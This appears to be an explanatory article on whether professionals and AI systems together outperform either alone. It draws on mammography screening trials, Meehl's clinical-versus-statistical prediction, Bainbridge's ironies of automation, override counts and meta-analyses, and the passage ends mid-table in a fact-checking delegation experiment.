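# Human-AI complementarity and substitution in professional judgement: designing systems that keep the human decision-maker engaged

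## What it means for AI to assist or replace professional judgement

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together are more accurate than either is alone. An organisation faces the question of how to achieve this when it gives an AI system part of a job that requires trained judgement, such as reading scans, granting parole or deciding benefit claims. It must then decide what role remains for the doctor, judge or caseworker. One option is substitution, in which the AI makes the decision that a professional used to make. Many working systems combine substitution with some form of assistance.

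In Swedish breast cancer screening, for example, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women, compared this double reading with a scheme in which an AI first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist on most scans, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, published by Lund University, the institution behind the trial, reports that reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29%.

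Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. The trial's paper in The Lancet, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), therefore compared interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of roughly eleven women per group of 53,000. This difference is the 12% in AusDoc's headline. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the AI scheme was no worse than double reading by more than a fixed margin, but it did not establish that the scheme misses fewer cancers.

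A screening clinic could arrange the same work in other ways:

- The AI decides. It reads the scan and sends out the all-clear or the recall letter, and no radiologist looks.
- The radiologist decides, with the AI's score next to the image.
- The AI drafts a finding, and nothing goes out until a radiologist approves it.
- The AI sends out results by itself while a radiologist monitors the stream and can step in.

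The second and third arrangements put a human in the loop, so no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. The last has a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. People use these phrases loosely, partly because "human in the loop" comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data. Someone placed to do one of these jobs may be unable to do another.

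An arrangement described as assistance can also be substitution in practice. If the radiologist signs whatever the AI drafts because the AI drafted it, the AI has replaced the radiologist's judgement. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this and advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

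### Why a person can improve and the pair still lose to the machine

Augmentation is a weaker achievement than complementarity. It means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone, though perhaps worse than the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, who call complementarity "synergy", reanalysed seven medical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, then saw an AI's answer, then made a final decision. Three of the seven show the possibilities:

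| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | Augmentation only |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | Augmentation only |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Complementarity |

A hospital that compared its radiologists' performance before and after introducing the knee system would find a gain of one point and might call the project a success. The comparison would not show that the AI alone would have scored three points higher than the radiologists using it.

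An override is a final decision by the person that differs from the AI's answer. Each right override adds one correct decision to the AI's solo score, and each wrong override removes one, so the pair beats the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. Similarly, the pair beats the unaided person exactly when the person changes their mind for the better more often than for the worse. Across the 1,548 knee judgements, the radiologists changed their minds for the better 47 times and for the worse 32 times, which accounts for the one-point gain over working unaided. They overrode the AI rightly 203 times and wrongly 249 times, which accounts for the three-point loss relative to the AI alone. In the spinal study there were 55 right overrides and 25 wrong ones, so the pair beat the AI.

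By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in all four studies without complementarity rejected correct advice at least five times as often as they gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. The failures were therefore mostly underreliance (rejecting the AI when it is right), with little overreliance (following it when it is wrong). Having clinicians commit to an answer first may have encouraged them to stick to it. Campagner and colleagues instead read the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI dulls the clinician's readiness to correct it. The AI was simulated in all four studies. The spinal result comes from a real system but rests on seven orthopaedists and 288 judgements.

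On 95% of the knee scans, at least one of the radiologist and the AI was right, so a pair that settled every disagreement correctly would have reached 95% accuracy instead of 77%. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) trace this potential for improvement to differences in the partners' information or abilities. They add that researchers have rarely seen it realised, and a large meta-analysis, discussed in the next section, supports this.

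### Meehl and the broken leg

The suspicion that the professional may add nothing is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared trained clinicians with statistical formulas at predicting what a person will do from the same facts. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in almost every comparison.

An early example comes from parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and work history, giving one point for each favourable fact. Only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares Burgess's method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists called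 a man unlikely to violate parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the method was right 86% of the time. When they called a man likely to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the method 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the method had to judge everyone.

Later reviews found similar results. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, the mechanical method was clearly better than clinicians in 46%, about level with them in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%.

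Recht argues that the result is close to a matter of definition. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A forecaster who has only the record must give all 100 the same probability $p$. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the average penalty is

$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2,$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.3$. The best possible forecast is the group's own rate, and a rate is something one gets by counting. Other ways of scoring may change the best answer, but it still depends only on that rate. Once everyone agrees to fix the data and judge by the average, intuition has nothing left to contribute.

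The argument identifies only the best forecast in hindsight, so it proves a little less than it seems to. A working formula must estimate the rate from past cases, which is difficult when records are detailed because hardly any two people match. The studies show that ordinary formulas come close enough to the best forecast to outperform professionals, and the algebra only explains why this is unsurprising. Formulas also become outdated. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades though they lose their value within years. Meehl also confined his claim to questions with a few possible answers, and he thought the clinician indispensable for open-ended ones.

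He also saw the obvious exception. A table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this Friday, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. Professionals who distrust algorithms often make the same valid point, that they can see something about the case that is missing from the data. This is the difference in information that Hemmer and colleagues describe.

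Meehl replied that broken legs can be checked by recording each time the clinician says "this one is different" and counting how often the clinician is right. If the exceptions do worse than the table, he wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him." This is the override count from the previous section, proposed seventy years earlier. The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays pass his test. The radiologists reading knees also caught some real errors, but they fail because they saw a larger number of exceptions that were not there.

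Recht himself objects that the average matters to the institution, while the person affected by the decision cares about one case. A doctor or judge with discretion may also weigh things that no scoring rule includes, which is a reason to keep discretion even if it does not improve accuracy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Meehl's comparison treats the clinician's skill as given. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what happens to that skill once a machine does the job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could because they thought operators were unreliable. They left operators the tasks they had not worked out how to automate, which in practice meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

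Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes experienced operators moving a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while novices make it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only watched for a year may have become a novice again. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more than average skill. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators on manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to find this out, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time.

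Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer was given the job because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Operators also get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

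Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument without an experiment, and parts of it apply poorly to the professions. A radiologist reading a stored image is not under the time pressure of an operator stabilising a runaway reactor, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her point about practice applies better. She observed that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A hospital whose AI now reads the easy scans is in a similar position, and there is direct evidence of skill loss among professionals, which a later section examines. Mitchell and colleagues apply the same irony to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves, because the person must follow a long chain of actions instead of judging one answer.

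Meehl gives reasons to let the formula decide and to ignore most of the expert's objections. Anyone who follows that advice creates the idle expert Bainbridge describes, yet has to hope that this expert will notice when the formula fails.

### Levels of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, long described the choice between assisting and replacing a person as a scale. The best-known version, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, at level 8 it tells them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it is set to report. At level 10 it ignores the person.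 The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the computer treats silence as approval.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. In the Swedish scheme, the AI had full control over how many radiologists would read a scan but no power to decide that a woman was healthy, so no single level of automation describes it. Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and wanted designers to judge each choice by its effects on the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

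### Two purposes of review

An organisation may keep a person in the process to get more correct decisions on average, or to catch the rare failure that would do great harm. Meehl used the first standard, and every percentage in the table above is based on it. EDPS takes the second view. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight and rejects the assumption that a human and a machine together simply work better.

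A reviewer who catches an AI's most serious errors can still lower its average accuracy. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 300 wrong. Five of those errors are large tumours it passed as healthy, because a new scanner produces images unlike any it was trained on. One reviewer corrects 100 of the ordinary errors, changes 40 correct answers to wrong ones and misses all five tumours. Accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.6%. Another reviewer catches all five tumours and corrects 20 ordinary errors, but changes 45 correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 97.0% to 96.8%. Researchers who measured only average accuracy would recommend removing the second reviewer, despite the tumours that reviewer found.

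In principle, one could put both purposes on a single scale by weighting each error by the harm it causes, but rare failures hardly appear in tests of ordinary size. If a failure occurs five times in 10,000 cases, a test on 500 cases will contain no instance of it nearly four times out of five, and such a test cannot show whether reviewers would have caught it. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women to compare interval cancers, which are a few times more common than such a failure.

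Design choices that help professionals correct individual errors can stop them from noticing when the whole system is failing, and vice versa. Sending a professional only the cases on which the AI reports low confidence is a sensible way to raise average accuracy, because it directs human effort to where the AI is weakest. But the professional may never see the scans from a new scanner. EDPS warns that a system often cannot detect that it has left the conditions it was built for, so it may report high confidence in wrong answers on all of those scans. A supervisor who reads no individual scans and only watches for a sudden drop in the recall rate corrects no ordinary errors, but might notice this failure in time to switch the system off.

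## Testing whether a person and an AI together beat either alone

An organisation can test for complementarity by recording, for each case in a sample, the person's judgement before seeing the AI's answer, the AI's answer, the final decision, and the correct answer. Comparing staff with and without the tool would not show how accurate the AI is alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate than the staff, they can improve simply by copying it. Unless law or ethics requires a person, it is then hard to justify keeping one in the process.

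### The eight patterns

The person's answer, the AI's answer and the final decision are each right or wrong, so every case falls into one of eight patterns. Campagner and colleagues write each pattern as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The counts below come from two of their seven medical studies.

| Pattern | What happened | Heart tracings (ECG) | Colorectal endoscopy |
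|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | All three answers right | 415 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Both right, but the person switches to a wrong answer | 0 | 173 |
| 101 | The person rightly overrides the AI | 71 | 954 |
| 100 | The person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 12 | 540 |
| 011 | The person accepts the AI's correction | 71 | 827 |
| 010 | The person wrongly overrides the AI | 102 | 251 |
| 001 | Both wrong, but the person then finds the right answer | 1 | 245 |
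| 000 | All three answers wrong | 168 | 1,126 |

Write $n_{101}$ for the number of cases in pattern 101, and so on. The AI is right wherever the middle digit is 1, and the final decision is right wherever the last digit is 1:

$$\text{AI} = n_{010}+n_{011}+n_{110}+n_{111}, \qquad \text{Final} = n_{001}+n_{011}+n_{101}+n_{111}.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the patterns in which both are right, and leaves

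$$\text{Final} - \text{AI} = (n_{101} - n_{010}) + (n_{001} - n_{110}).$$

The first bracket is the number of AI errors that the person rightly overrode, minus the number of correct AI answers that the person wrongly overrode. The second covers cases where the final decision departs from an answer that both partners shared. It is usually small, because people seldom abandon an answer that the machine has just confirmed. (The override counts given earlier for knees and spines include both brackets.) The same subtraction for the person gives

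$$\text{Final} - \text{Person} = (n_{011} - n_{100}) + (n_{001} - n_{110}).$$

Dividing these counts by the number of cases gives differences in accuracy. Both equations follow from counting alone, so they hold for any data, however the person reaches their decisions.

In the ECG study, 21 medical professionals at the University Hospital of Siena made 840 decisions about heartbeat patterns. The researchers simulated the AI by supplying its answers instead of running a working system. The final decisions included $(71-12)+(1-0) = 60$ more correct answers than the professionals gave unaided, which raised accuracy from 59% to 66%. The AI alone scored 70%, so the final decisions had 30 fewer correct answers than if nobody had overridden it: $(71-102)+(1-0) = -30$.

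In the colorectal study, which used a real AI, 21 endoscopists judged lesions in 504 video clips, for 10,580 recorded decisions. The endoscopists were correct 77% of the time unaided, the AI 73%, and the final decisions 80%. The final decisions included $(954-251)+(245-173) = 775$ more correct answers than the AI gave and $(827-540)+(245-173) = 359$ more than the endoscopists gave unaided.

In 245 cases, the endoscopist was initially wrong and so was the AI, but the endoscopist then got it right, which cannot have come from copying the AI. Perhaps looking at the clip again was enough. If so, some of the gain came from the second look rather than the AI. Having a comparison group answer twice without AI would test this.

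The sample size this test needs depends more on the number of overrides than on the number of cases. The ECG result rests on 174 overrides, 72 right and 102 wrong. If each override were equally likely to be right or wrong, the gap between the two counts would stay within about 26 in 95% of repetitions. The observed gap of 30 is only just outside that range, and the real range is wider because the same few people made many decisions each. In a study of small-bowel endoscopy that Campagner and colleagues count as a failure, clinicians made 339 right overrides and 360 wrong ones. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 21, so a fair reading is that the pair and the AI performed equally well.

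### When the pair wins

If the final decision always keeps an answer that both partners share, the second bracket is zero, and the pair beats both partners exactly when $n_{101} > n_{010}$ and $n_{011} > n_{100}$. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions human correction and algorithmic correction. If people sometimes abandon shared answers, then by the same identity $n_{101} - n_{010}$ and $n_{011} - n_{100}$ must each exceed $n_{110} - n_{001}$, the net number of right answers lost that way.

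They also show that only one of the two conditions needs checking when the pair keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree. If the AI is the more accurate partner, a pair that beats the AI also beats the person, so the test is whether the person's overrides correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce. For a hospital whose AI is more accurate than its doctors, how often the doctors accept the AI's corrections doesn't show whether the hospital needs them for accuracy.

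A related idea in the research is "appropriate reliance", which here means that people accept the AI's corrections more often than they reject them, and resist its errors more often than they give in to them. This differs from complementarity, and a team can have one without the other. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians rejected a simulated AI's corrections 345 times and accepted them 174 times, which is clear underreliance. The final decisions still scored 84%, against 83% for the clinicians alone and 80% for the AI alone.

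### The dominance trap

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies that found no complementarity, and less accurate in all three that found it. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to the dulling effect of a strong AI, but their counts support a more mundane explanation for much of the pattern.

In the ECG study, the professionals and the AI disagreed 256 times. The AI was right in 173 of these cases and the professionals in 83. The professionals kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and 59% of the cases where they were wrong, so they had some sense of when to hold out. But because the AI was right about 2.1 times as often as they were, they would have had to keep right answers about 2.1 times as readily as wrong ones to match the AI alone, and they kept them only 1.5 times as readily.

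The clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study were worse at judging when to keep their own answer. They kept it in 78% of disagreements where they were right and 66% where they were wrong, a ratio of only 1.2. They still achieved complementarity because they were more accurate than the AI and were right in most of the disagreements.

A strong AI is hard to improve on, even for a reviewer who has stayed alert while using it. If an AI gets 990 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers introduces about 20 errors. Even if the reviewer also corrected all 10 of the AI's mistakes, the pair would still make more errors than the AI alone.

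Clinicians in the two studies with real AI systems were also much better at judging when to keep their own answer than any group in the other five studies, which used simulated AI. When the endoscopists disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 64% of cases where they were right and 23% where they were wrong. For the orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays, the figures were 90% and 19%. Real systems may tend to fail on images that also look odd to a clinician, whereas simulated errors can occur on images that look normal. Two studies are too few to settle this, but an organisation should be wary of testing its reviewers on made-up AI answers.

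### Errors that do not overlap

A pair can only gain by choosing between its members' answers if the members make different mistakes. Let $e_H$ and $e_A$ be the error rates of the person and the AI. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H\,e_A + C,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of their errors, meaning how much more often they fail together than chance would produce. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls it "excess joint error". Two partners who are each 80% accurate and err independently are both wrong in 4% of cases, so perfect choices between their answers would reach 96%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong in 12% of cases and the ceiling drops to 88%. At a correlation of 1 there is nothing to choose between.

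*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives an upper limit on this correlation. Above that limit, no rule that weights the partners by their confidence can achieve complementarity. The limit falls as both partners become more accurate.

Low correlation between the partners' errors makes complementarity possible but does not guarantee it. The counts from the ECG and endoscopy studies both give a correlation of about 0.35. In each study, choosing the right answer whenever either partner had it would have added about ten points to the stronger partner's score. With the AI's help, the endoscopists scored three points above the stronger partner, while the ECG readers scored nearly four below. In the knee study, the errors were almost uncorrelated and about fourteen points were available, but the radiologists working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone.

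Hemmer and colleagues tested both of their proposed sources of differences in error, information and ability. In the first experiment, people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimate and gave a final figure. The AI knew each house's address, size and number of rooms. Half the participants had only these facts, and the rest also saw a photograph of the house. The AI's average error was $163,080. Without photographs, the pair's average error was $160,095, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the AI alone. With photographs, the pair's error was $148,009, a statistically significant improvement, even though people with photographs had a much larger average error than the AI when they worked alone ($200,510).

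The second experiment held the information fixed and varied the AI. People classified 15 distorted images with one of two AI systems, each wrong on four of the 15. One system tended to fail on the same images as people, while the researchers had trained the other to do well on images that people find hard. Pairs with the first system made errors on 24.7% of images, compared with 14.6% for pairs with the second, though people in the two groups scored about the same when working alone.

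That is a large effect, but the two systems were equally accurate only because of how the images were chosen. On the full test set, the complementary system had an error rate of 34%, against 27% for the ordinary one. An organisation that bought the complementary system would be accepting a system that is seven percentage points less accurate on its own, in the hope that its staff would make up the difference. The experiment doesn't establish that they would on an ordinary mix of cases.

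Some natural differences do exist. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that human and AI errors hardly overlapped on a dataset called Hidden Agenda, where it suggests leaving technical threats to the AI and social manipulation to people. Across its tasks, though, the cases in which a person could correct the AI were relatively few. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models correlate positively. Its researchers tried to change this by prompting the models to be contrarian, to anticipate human mistakes or to use different information. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, one produced a negative correlation. (Complementarity does not strictly need a negative correlation, as the endoscopists show, but it would have made the gain more secure.)

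People also misjudge the overlap between what they know and what the AI knows. Suppose a caseworker and an AI both read an employer's letter that gives the wrong dates, and both conclude that a benefit claim is false. If the caseworker treats the AI's answer as independent confirmation, she counts the letter twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who makes this mistake, and finds that a weak AI can make the worker less accurate than she would be alone. As the two share more information, the AI must be more capable before the pair beats the person, but a less capable AI is enough to beat the pair. The range of AI capability in which the pair does best therefore narrows from both ends, and an AI above that range does better alone.

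Seeing an AI's answer can make people's judgement less independent, and the gain from combining the two depends on that independence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* therefore proposes measuring people's accuracy separately on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. In the endoscopy data, where the AI was right, the endoscopists' accuracy rose from 86% unaided to 95% in the final decision. Where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 42%, so they caught fewer of the AI's errors than they would have working alone. The pair was still more accurate overall than either partner, so average accuracy hides this loss, which matters to an organisation that keeps reviewers mainly to catch AI failures.

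### What a hundred experiments found

Seven medical studies are a small and uneven sample. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments covered tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews and gave 370 comparisons. The researchers put these on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

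People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner, human or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, there was clear augmentation but no complementarity, and using only the stronger partner would have given better results.

The average combines two opposite effects. The pair did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the stronger partner (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same design on several tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%, four points below the AI. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%.

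Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That may be so, but we would expect a reversal even if they aren't. A person who is more accurate than the AI is right in most of their disagreements, so keeping their own answer usually helps. It usually hurts when the person is less accurate, because they are wrong in most of the disagreements. This matters most when the person has the last word, as they did in over 95% of the systems.

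The other difference was between deciding and creating. Tasks with a fixed set of options, such as choosing a diagnosis, showed a loss of 0.27. Open-ended tasks, such as writing text or making an image, showed a gain of 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can do, so each partner can do what suits it. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

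Showing the AI's confidence and showing an explanation of its answer are both popular remedies, but neither made a detectable difference on average. These results are discouraging for professional judgement, which mostly means deciding. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) quotes Vaccaro's warning that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. Her first recommendation is to check whether the combination beats people or AI working alone.

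### Whether the result still holds

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models, and the loss may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23.

A newer synthesis by the same team suggests that it did not fade. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, select experiments involving generative AI and extract the results. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after outlying experiments were removed.

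The second figure rests on 171 comparisons out of 1,955, because few experimenters had measured the AI alone, and those who did may have chosen unusual tasks. The automated pipeline is another source of error. A separate AI auditor agreed with 83% of its decisions about which papers to include, and the team itself checked 30 papers at each stage. Because peer review takes time, the systems in published experiments are generally weaker than those an organisation can buy now. If stronger AI widens the gap between the partners, the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect the pair to do better.

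The update did find larger gains, for both augmentation and complementarity, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that pairs do better when they divide the work than when each does all of it. But the comparison is between different experiments, so something else about those tasks may explain the difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) challenge the pessimistic reading more directly in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis to see what chance participants had to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. Where people got both feedback and explanations, the pair tended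 to beat the better partner (*g* = 0.30). Where they got explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.31).

Berger and colleagues are right that these experiments reveal little about experienced users. Their case for feedback is weaker. It rests on 24 comparisons, with a credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else fixed. Feedback is also scarce in the professions where this matters. A radiologist may learn of a missed cancer two years later or never, and a judge who refuses parole does not find out what the prisoner would have done if released. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback impedes learning. Their result is a good reason to run an experiment that varies only feedback, and perhaps for organisations to show staff the outcomes they do have, but it doesn't overturn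 the average result.

Syntheses of clinical studies support the same general picture, but less precisely. The abstract reposted in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* covers 52 studies and reports that AI can improve clinicians' performance, though full complementarity is rare. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of these measured diagnostic accuracy, and their pooled result is compatible with effects ranging from a large harm to a thirtyfold benefit. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not always outperform it.

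### What laboratory tests leave out

Laboratory experiments usually give the person and the AI the same file. In practice, a doctor has also talked to the patient, and a caseworker may know that a claimant's landlord writes unreliable letters. In the house-price experiment, the person and the AI together only matched the AI alone, but they beat it when the person could also see a photograph. Tests that leave out such private information probably understate what professionals add. Replaying archived cases to staff has the same problem, because the archive contains little beyond what the AI can read. A better method is to run the AI on live cases, let the professional decide first with everything they would normally know, then show them the AI's answer and record whether they change their mind.

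A drawback of recording the first judgement is that people may then defend it. The 52 clinical studies showed larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they answered first. If staff will see both at once in normal use, the organisation needs a second group that works that way. It cannot sort that group's cases into the eight patterns, but it can compare the group's accuracy with the AI's.

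The participants are another limitation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Novices are probably weaker than the AI, and pairs do badly when the human is the weaker partner. These results may therefore be too pessimistic for a specialist working with a mediocre system, but about right for one whose AI is better than they are.

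Mistakes also have little consequence for participants. People in the house-price experiment earned £5, plus £1 if they finished in the top tenth. A professional who signs a decision may face a complaint or a lawsuit, which could make them check more carefully, or habitually agree with the machine because that looks safer. Laboratory studies are little help in predicting which. These studies also tend to count all errors equally, although a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary recall. An organisation can partly address this by filling in the table of patterns twice, once for people who have the disease and once for people who do not. A pair may look better overall because it raises fewer false alarms, even though it misses more cancers than the AI would alone.

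All of this assumes that someone knows the correct answer for each case, which is often the hardest data to get. A court that releases only the defendants it trusts cannot learn how the others would have behaved, so it cannot score the AI's advice to release them. Where an expert panel decides the correct answers, its members should not see the AI's answers, or they may copy its errors and the test will count those errors as correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, found that most measured short-term task performance and few tracked patient outcomes.

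Finally, a short experiment can't show how staff will work with the AI over months. They may learn where it is weak, or they may stop checking. Extra time per case also matters to a clinic with a queue, but there is little evidence on it. Wang and colleagues found three studies of time, which on average showed no difference between clinicians with and without a language model, give or take about five minutes. A supplier's update can also make the AI more accurate than the staff when it used to be less accurate. Overrides that used to improve accuracy will then start to reduce it, even if the staff are as good as before.

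## Dividing cases between the AI and the professional

A person may improve on the AI's answer in some cases and worsen it in others, so an organisation can use delegation, a rule that sends some cases to a person and lets the AI decide the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, derive such a rule for yes-or-no decisions and test it on 3,501 people. The figures below come from their August 2026 revision, which includes a projection for a much stronger AI.

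### The rule

1. Obtain a calibrated probability $x$ that the answer is yes. An AI's raw scores are often too high or too low. To correct them, the organisation sorts past cases into narrow bins by raw score and replaces each score with the share of cases in its bin where the answer was yes. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$.
2. Estimate $V(x)$, the share of cases that people get right after seeing $x$. This requires records of people deciding with the AI's probability in front of them.
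3. Let the AI decide wherever $\max(x, 1-x)$ is greater than $V(x)$, and give people the other cases.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to fact-checking, where $x$ is the probability that a statement is true. When the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, it calls the statement true and is right 81% of the time. People who see "81%" are right about 79% of the time, so the AI should decide. When the AI gives a statement a 57% chance, it is right only 57% of the time and people are right 64% of the time, so a person should decide. Over 1,000 statements of each kind, following the rule produces about 20 more correct answers than leaving the first kind to people, and about 70 more than leaving the second kind to the AI.

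The accuracy argument for automating the confident cases depends on people using the AI's advice badly: they do worse than the AI even though they can see its answer and could copy it. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse, so the rule would give the AI nothing to decide alone. If training fixed the problem, the accuracy argument would no longer apply, though automation would still save time.

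$V(x)$ combines everything that affects people's accuracy, including their knowledge, their biases and how hard they try, and the organisation doesn't need to separate these. But $V$ must stay the same when the division of cases changes, so that people who see "57%" do equally well however the other cases are handled. If this holds, the organisation can predict how any other division would perform from the records of one arrangement in which people see $x$ for every case.

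### The fact-checking experiment

Participants judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with their accuracy, and they saw the right answer after every statement.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each, with the AI's probability for each statement on the screen. They got 73.5% right and the AI alone would have got 73.3%, but the gap varied widely between cases. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. At a probability of 0.5, where the AI would do no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

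Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it equally likely to be true or false. Checking less would be reasonable if they then followed the AI, but they still overrode it too often.

The second stage, in September 2024, tested five policies on 2,000 new people. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each policy. For the two policies with delegation, the accuracy figures include the statements that the AI decided.

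| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
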